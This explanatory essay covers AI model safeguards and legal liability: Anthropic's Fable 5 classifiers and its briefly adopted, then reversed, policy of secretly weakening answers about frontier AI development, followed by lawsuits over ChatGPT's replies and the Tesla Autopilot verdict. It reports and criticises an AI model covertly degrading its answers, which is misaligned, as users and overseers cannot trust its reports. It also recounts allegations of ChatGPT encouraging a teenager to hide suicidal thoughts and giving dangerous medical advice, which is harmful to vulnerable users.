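Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights but different enforced limits and permitted users. Fable is for general use. Its classifiers flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic said in its launch post that this affected under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of the flagged requests would be harmless.

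Mythos has some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it at first only to vetted partners who defend critical software, because the same answer can help an attacker as much as a defender. Classifiers screen the question but have little information about who is asking, and vetting supplies some of it.

The split also affects how to read the test results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic (2026) reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos, 84.3% for Fable and 82.7% for Opus alone. Fable handed over to Opus in 20.9% of its trials. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests more ordinary software repairs, Mythos scored 95.5% and Fable 95%. Anthropic could publish which subjects it limits and how the limits affect performance without revealing how its classifiers recognise a request.

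### The limits that users couldn't see

Fable's first system card described other safeguards, against requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch post left these safeguards out of its list, although it promised that users would be informed whenever Opus took over.

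Anthropic limited this help because it worried about speeding up rival developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. It hid the limit because the companies that worried it most were also the most likely to ignore its terms, which already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a company statement explaining the secrecy. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false alarms. This argument is serious, and Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that a visible notice makes evasion much easier and forces the developer to block far more legitimate work to compensate.

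The critics objected most to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, considered the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but legitimate. But he wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Some critics also suspected that Anthropic was protecting its lead. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that the company could still use its best model for its own AI research.

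*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also objects that users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier classifiers. The safeguards could also become broader without anyone outside Anthropic noticing. Safety researchers whose work resembled frontier development couldn't tell whether the limits applied to them, and some hesitated to use the model at all.

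The low average rate did little to reassure such people. Suppose 2% of Fable's answers are poor for ordinary reasons, and every deliberately limited answer is poor too. If the limit affects 0.03% of a user's requests, the chance that a given poor answer was deliberate is about 1.5%. For a team that triggers the limit in 10% of its requests, the chance is about 85%. Users could not tell which figure was closer to their own. Mowshowitz argues that such widespread suspicion does more damage than a visible limit that triggers ten times as often.

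Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, apologised and called it "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limit on frontier AI development but made it visible. In the company's apps, flagged requests now go to Opus, and the user sees a notice. The API blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, unless the customer has set up a fallback. Anthropic warned that false alarms might increase, and soon at least one user was wrongly switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The user thought Opus did the work so well that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

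### Hiding a limit and hiding how it works

The first card disclosed that the limit existed, to anyone who found the passage, and listed some of the techniques Anthropic would use to weaken an answer. But users couldn't tell whether Anthropic had weakened the answer they were reading, which was what they most needed to know.

When a developer keeps its classifier's workings private, users can still see that the model has refused or that a different one has answered, and they can complain, rephrase an innocent question or go elsewhere. A developer that secretly weakens an answer misleads users about its quality. If Anthropic had treated cybersecurity the same way, a hospital's IT team might have asked Fable to check its software, received a deliberately poor review and concluded that the software was safe.

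The clinic has a similar interest in visible limits. At launch, Fable routed most requests related to biology and chemistry to Opus. If those included a patient's question about a medicine, a model the clinic had never tested would write the reply. If the clinic were notified, it could send the message to a nurse instead.

Mowshowitz replies to the angriest critics that every developer suppresses some outputs through training, and that users can't see this either. He has a point, and developers often don't know everything their training has suppressed. But they do know about limits they built on purpose, so they can disclose them.

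Anthropic's later account of its cybersecurity safeguards shows how much a developer can explain safely. It describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers deliberately block, and acknowledges that this margin was larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. This explanation can help a programmer understand why Fable refused to help with a bug, while giving an attacker very little information about how to get past the classifiers.

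### Delayed disclosure and vetted access

In computer security, a standard compromise is for researchers to report a flaw privately and publish it once the maker has had time to fix it, often about a month later. This would suit a specific weakness that lets people get dangerous help from a hosted model, provided the delay has a fixed end date. Without one, a developer could postpone both the repair and the announcement indefinitely. Delaying disclosure of untested conditions makes less sense, because there may be no known flaw to repair.

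Developers could decide which entries to delay by using a scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate techniques for bypassing safeguards. It scores each technique on how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. An entry for an untested triage service in Tagalog would score lowest on capability, so misuse would be no reason to delay publishing it.

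Vetted access restricts information or capabilities to people the developer has checked. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An application process is fairer than an invitation, at least if the developer publishes its criteria.

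Someone still has to choose who gets access, and it may not be the developer. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that when the US government began to relax its export controls, it first let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. A security team at a hospital in Manila would have had to wait, however good its reasons for wanting access. Checking identities is also difficult. The original order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

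Sharing information only with vetted people works best for details of how safeguards detect misuse, which a few outside testers need to check the safeguards. It works badly for the list of untested conditions, because a developer can't identify everyone who might build on its model. If that list were restricted, a clinic would have to pass a security check to learn that nobody had tested the model for triage in its patients' language.

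## Who is responsible when a model is used outside its envelope?

Several parties often share responsibility. A deployer that ignores a clear limit takes on much of it, but the developer can still be partly responsible if it encouraged the use, or could have expected or easily prevented it. The most informative American case so far is about a car, because the main lawsuits over ChatGPT haven't reached a verdict.

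### Four routes to responsibility

The permitted uses matter most under contract law, which governs the companies that accepted the terms. If the clinic sends out symptom advice that no nurse has reviewed, it breaks the usage policy, and the developer can close its account. If a patient then sues the developer, it may be able to recover its losses from the clinic if the terms include an indemnity (a promise to cover such costs). But the terms can't take away the patient's right to sue, because she never agreed to them.

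Negligence is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. One form is failing to warn people about a non-obvious danger that the company knew about or should have known about. The conditions a developer tested are important evidence of what it knew and what it never checked.

A developer may not have to warn patients directly. In a 2016 asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty by warning the buyer, or by selling to a buyer that already understands the danger, if it actually and reasonably relies on that buyer to pass the warning on. A direct notice to the clinic could therefore protect the developer, but a sentence deep in a 300-page system card might not if the developer had no reason to think the clinic would find it.

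Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Florida courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The first test covers products "used as intended or in a manner reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer", so it also applies to foreseeable uses that the developer did not intend.

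This route also requires a court to treat the AI system as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, but only where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also refused to dismiss the company's founders from the case. The defendant companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before the claims were tested at trial.

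Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. They can penalise misleading claims about a model, and in the EU they can hold a deployer to a provider's duties if the deployer changes a system's purpose.

### Foreseeable misuse and comparative fault

Foreseeable misuse is use that breaks a developer's instructions but that the developer could reasonably have expected. If a usage policy requires a nurse to approve symptom advice, a developer can expect some clinics to skip this step when they are short-staffed. The developer would find it much harder to predict that someone would use the same model to decide which wild mushrooms are safe to serve, though this is more plausible than it may seem.

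A manufacturer can be liable even when its product was misused. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and the jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. Ordinary misuse usually leads to comparative fault, where the jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility. If a patient suffers $1 million in damage and is 20% at fault, she can recover at most $800,000.

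States differ on what happens when one defendant can't pay. In some, the others still owe only their own shares. In California, an injured person can generally collect all her economic losses, such as medical bills, from any one defendant at fault, but only that defendant's share of the damages for pain and suffering. California also bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that another person or company was at fault.

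A developer's own tests can make it easier to prove that misuse was foreseeable. A developer that has tested how a model responds to a forbidden request can hardly argue later that nobody could have expected that request. This could discourage testing if test records were used only against the developer, but they can also show that the developer took reasonable care.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawsuit became the best-known case about responsibility for a chatbot's replies.

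*Complaint* (2025), filed by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, makes seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are an unfair competition claim under California law, a wrongful death claim, and a survival action, which lets a family pursue claims the dead person could have brought.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. It calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", including its memory of personal details, humanlike mannerisms and tendency to validate whatever he wrote. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline without stopping the conversations, and that Altman bypassed safety procedures to release the model, GPT-4o, sooner. The family wants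 damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports that the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. To the extent that anything could count as a cause, the company pointed to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It noted that its terms prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the output as their only source of factual information.

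OpenAI's list combines several different arguments. The ban on seeking self-harm advice supports the claim that the use was "unauthorised". It is harder to argue that the use was "unintended", because OpenAI offered a general chatbot for personal conversation. "Unforeseeable" is the hardest claim to support, because a company that bans a use has evidently foreseen it.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. He also accused the company of ignoring the allegations about rushed testing and changes to its rules on self-harm conversations. In effect, the family argues that ChatGPT was intended for long, intimate conversations like Adam's, even if some of his requests were not permitted.

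OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This helps the family somewhat because it shows that the failure was possible, but it came more than four months after Adam's death. To show what OpenAI knew while Adam was using ChatGPT, the family would need earlier evidence, such as internal test results. If OpenAI had published those results at the time, the family might have known about the risk, though few parents read a system card before their child uses ChatGPT for homework.

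### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate the Raine case with 11 others. The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists suits from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties. The combined proceeding is JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it.

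The February order was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or whether Adam had misused it. It found the cases complex enough to manage together and put them on hold until a coordinating trial judge took over. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations, which include reinforcing delusions, endorsing suicidal thoughts and giving people information about how to harm themselves.

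In October, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco and expected them to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Accounts published by then describe no ruling on the central claims.

In a related case in April 2026, a San Francisco judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The court required OpenAI to enforce a limit on one user but did not decide whether the company was liable for what he had allegedly done.

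In another case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself is suing over ChatGPT's alleged part in his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop that suit. The mother's estate has a separate case in the California proceeding. A misuse defence is harder to apply to her because she wasn't the user.

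OpenAI has also argued that it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University planned, and that it had no relevant duty to warn. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made these arguments in asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting. The first argument is narrower than denying that anyone could foresee violent misuse in general.

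Two recent suits over medical advice are closer to the clinic's problem. In one, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In the other, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). These are allegations too, and no clinic provided ChatGPT to the users. If one had, OpenAI could have tried to shift some of the blame to it.

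### The attorneys general and OpenAI's safety claims

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. Bernard and Hendrix also describe allegations that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, and that people could easily get around some of its safeguards.

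Florida filed a similar suit in June. A federal judge returned it to state court in September, according to Dickerson (2026) in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The ruling decided only which court would hear the state's consumer-protection claims.

The misuse defence is weaker against a claim about misleading statements. The states don't have to show that a particular user followed the terms if they can show that OpenAI misled the public about the product. An accurate published envelope would help a developer against such a claim, but only if its advertising matched the published limits. A company that promised parents a safe product but disclosed its weaknesses only in technical documents would still have to explain the discrepancy.

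### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit for that road, and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it and drove through a stop sign into a parked car. The impact pushed the car into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

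Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was only for highways and limited-access roads with an attentive driver. Tesla did not enforce this published limit on road type, so McGee could use Autosteer on a two-lane country road, outside the system's operational design domain.

Tesla asked the court to decide the case before trial. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed the claim that McGee's car had a manufacturing fault, but sent the claims about Autopilot's design and warnings to a jury. At this stage the court only had to decide whether a reasonable jury could find against Tesla.

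The court accepted that McGee had failed to drive safely, but a harm can have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla made the crash more likely by allowing Autopilot on roads where it knew the technology was unlikely to work, and that the system didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which temporarily disabled Autopilot because he wasn't paying attention. He could reset it by shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did little to restrict his use.

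The ruling on warnings is relevant to a published envelope. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but didn't mention that they could die if they ignored this. The court considered such messages closer to instructions than warnings. The manual mentioned serious injury and death, and its wording appeared clear, but McGee hadn't read it. Not reading a manual would normally defeat a claim that its warnings were inadequate. But the plaintiffs' expert testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, so a jury could find Tesla partly to blame for McGee's not reading it.

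The jury reached its verdict in August 2025. It found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog (2025). The total award was $329 million (*Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*), including $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. The remaining $129 million was compensation, and Tesla owed a third of it:

$$0.33 \times \$129\text{ million} \approx \$42.6\text{ million}$$

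Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides Tesla's share of the compensatory damages into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. With punitive damages, Tesla owes about $243 million. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault, but Tesla owes 74% of the total award because McGee's share of the fault reduced only the compensatory damages. McGee had settled separately.

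Tesla refused to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Fortune (2025). It later asked for a new trial or a smaller award. Judge Beth Bloom denied the request in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, the Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, and its latest update on the case is from July.

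### The case for blaming only the driver

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups defend Tesla in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that nobody in 2019 expected a car to restrict driver assistance by location (geofencing), that this wasn't standard in the industry, and that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. In their view, the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others, and companies will respond by offering fewer safety features.

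The causal argument against Tesla is also open to challenge. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car. But they argued that Autopilot had made him complacent. McGee testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, which supports their argument but doesn't prove what he would have done without Autopilot.

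The Tesla appeal could change the outcome, and lawmakers could change the rules. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it. According to Electrek, the arguments for the bill overlapped with those the state attorney general's office made in the appeal. Florida is suing OpenAI over its products while the state's attorney general supports arguments for limiting carmakers' liability.

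Whatever happens on appeal, who was harmed will probably still matter. The Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon, by contrast, was a bystander who had made no mistake and never accepted Tesla's terms. The clinic's patients use the assistant, but they don't choose the model or decide whether a nurse reviews its replies, so a jury may see them as closer to bystanders than to McGee.

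The argument from unenforced limits is also stronger for some limits than for others. A developer could detect that a medical assistant is answering messages in Tagalog and block the replies or warn the clinic, much as Tesla could have used a map to restrict Autopilot. The developer can't detect whether a nurse has approved a reply. But if its misuse monitoring showed the assistant sending symptom advice straight to patients for months, its position would start to resemble Tesla's after the twentieth strikeout.

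### How Article 25 can turn a deployer into a provider

If a deployer changes an AI system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, the deployer becomes the provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act and takes over the original provider's regulatory duties. The same happens to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that stays high-risk.

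Suppose the clinic is in Rome, buys a chatbot sold only for booking appointments, and uses it to decide which patients need emergency care. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the clinic would probably become the provider. Even if it thought it was only changing the chatbot's instructions, the clinic would need to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation, design suitable human oversight and show that the system complies with the Act.

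The result depends on the supplier's statement of intended uses. If the supplier had advertised the chatbot for triage, the clinic wouldn't have changed its purpose, and the supplier would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. If the clinic had built the assistant itself on a general-purpose model, it would have been the provider even without Article 25. In either case, the developer would keep its separate duties for the model.

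When responsibility moves to the clinic, the original supplier normally has to cooperate and give the clinic the information it needs to comply. The supplier does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A short published exclusion can therefore protect the supplier both by making the change of purpose obvious and by removing its duty to help. The clinic would then have more responsibility than the supplier but less information, although it would have had a clear warning.

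These duties are part of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. In the meantime, the clinic would still have to comply with existing medical device and negligence law.

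### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation, which the AI Act mostly leaves to other laws. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, a deadline the omnibus didn't change. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

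The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and how the maker presents it, including the instructions. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.

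Warnings count as part of how the maker presents a product, but they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore can't escape liability by listing every conceivable failure. It also can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person under the directive.

Under the directive, a court may reduce a manufacturer's liability if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party also contributed to the harm. If a European court heard a case like *Benavides* under these rules and found the car defective, Tesla could owe the victims all of their compensation. It would then have to recover the driver's share from him.

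A clinic that builds its own assistant counts as a manufacturer, even if only the clinic uses it. The model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component, but not if the defect comes from how the clinic designed the assistant. A published envelope would help a court decide whether the defect was in the model or in the clinic's design. If the developer had warned against using the model without a nurse and the clinic did so anyway, the defect would more likely be in the clinic's design.

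An injured patient may also get to see the private parts of the envelope. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. A developer that kept its Tagalog results private to avoid embarrassment might have to produce them in court.

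The directive covers only claims that don't require proof of fault. The European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on negligence claims involving AI in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

### Disclaimers narrower than the marketing

If published limits reduce liability, a company has a reason to publish very narrow ones while still advertising broadly. For example, Microsoft promoted Copilot as an everyday assistant, while its terms for individuals said it was for entertainment purposes only.

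Suppose someone asked Copilot for the dose of a medicine, followed a wrong answer and came to harm. Microsoft could argue that the user had accepted the terms and should have known better. A jury might well give the user part of the blame, especially if Copilot had told them to check with a pharmacist. McGee's 67% share of the blame shows how much a person's own carelessness can matter.

But the entertainment clause probably wouldn't fully protect Microsoft. It doesn't mention medicine, what mistakes Copilot might make, or what could happen to someone who relied on it, so it is a weak warning by the reasoning in *Benavides*. American courts also generally refuse to let sellers of new products use disclaimers to avoid liability for personal injury, although they may disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. In the EU, the clause wouldn't block a product liability claim under the new directive.

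Broad marketing can also weaken a precise disclaimer. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida considered Tesla's advertising when it asked whether the danger of relying on Autopilot was obvious. In one commercial, Tesla had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, but this didn't matter because the test for obviousness was what a reasonable person would think. Medical regulators similarly infer a product's intended use from its marketing.

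OpenAI's clause about not relying on ChatGPT as the only source of facts is more sensible than Microsoft's because it is good advice for nearly any use, but it is so general that the clinic learns very little from it. A developer that wants its limits to count should name the use, explain the danger and make sure its sales staff don't contradict the warning. For example, it could name the use and explain the danger by writing, "We have not tested medical triage in Tagalog, and the model may miss an emergency."

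### Who would pay for the clinic's mistake?

Suppose the clinic has hired its night nurse, so it is allowed to use the assistant. A patient writes in Tagalog about chest pain. The assistant tells her to wait until morning, the nurse approves the reply too quickly, and the patient has a heart attack. Her damages are $1 million, and she did nothing wrong.

The clinic skipped its own tests, so it doesn't know that the model misses about one urgent message in 20. In the first row of the table, the developer tested triage in Tagalog with easy textbook messages and found no mistakes. In the second row, it never tested this use, although it markets the model for sorting patients' messages. The amounts in the table are invented, and a real jury could divide them very differently.

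| | Published | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the tested conditions** | Developer $650,000, clinic $350,000, because the clinic relied on a misleading result | Developer $400,000, clinic $600,000, because the clinic had no result to rely on |
| **Outside the tested conditions** | Developer $150,000, clinic $850,000, because the clinic ignored a stated gap | Developer $500,000, clinic $500,000, because the developer marketed the use without mentioning the gap |

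In the two rows, the developer's share falls by $350,000 when it publishes the gap, because the clinic knew it had to run its own test, but rises by $250,000 when it publishes the flawed result, because that result gave the clinic a reason to skip that test.

Describing each test precisely would be safer for a developer than publishing its gaps and hiding its results. If the developer had disclosed that its test used 300 textbook messages with no slang or spelling mistakes, the clinic would have had less reason to trust the result for messages from real patients, and the developer's share might have fallen below $400,000.

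Hiding a bad result would be much riskier. If the developer's private test had found that the model missed one urgent message in 20, a jury might make the developer pay $800,000 of the compensation and add punitive damages. A jury could also reasonably raise the developer's share from $150,000 to $500,000 or more if the developer published the gap but its sales staff told the clinic that the model was ready for triage in Tagalog.

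If the clinic had no nurse, it would also be outside the permitted uses, so its share of responsibility would rise in every cell. But if the developer had noticed that there was no nurse and kept selling the clinic access, some of that increase could move back to the developer.

In Rome, under the new directive, the patient could claim the full amount from either company if its product was defective and caused the harm. The table would then matter mainly when the two companies divided the compensation between themselves. If the developer had published the gap, it might avoid paying anything by showing that the model was sound and that the defect came from the clinic's decision to build a triage service on it.
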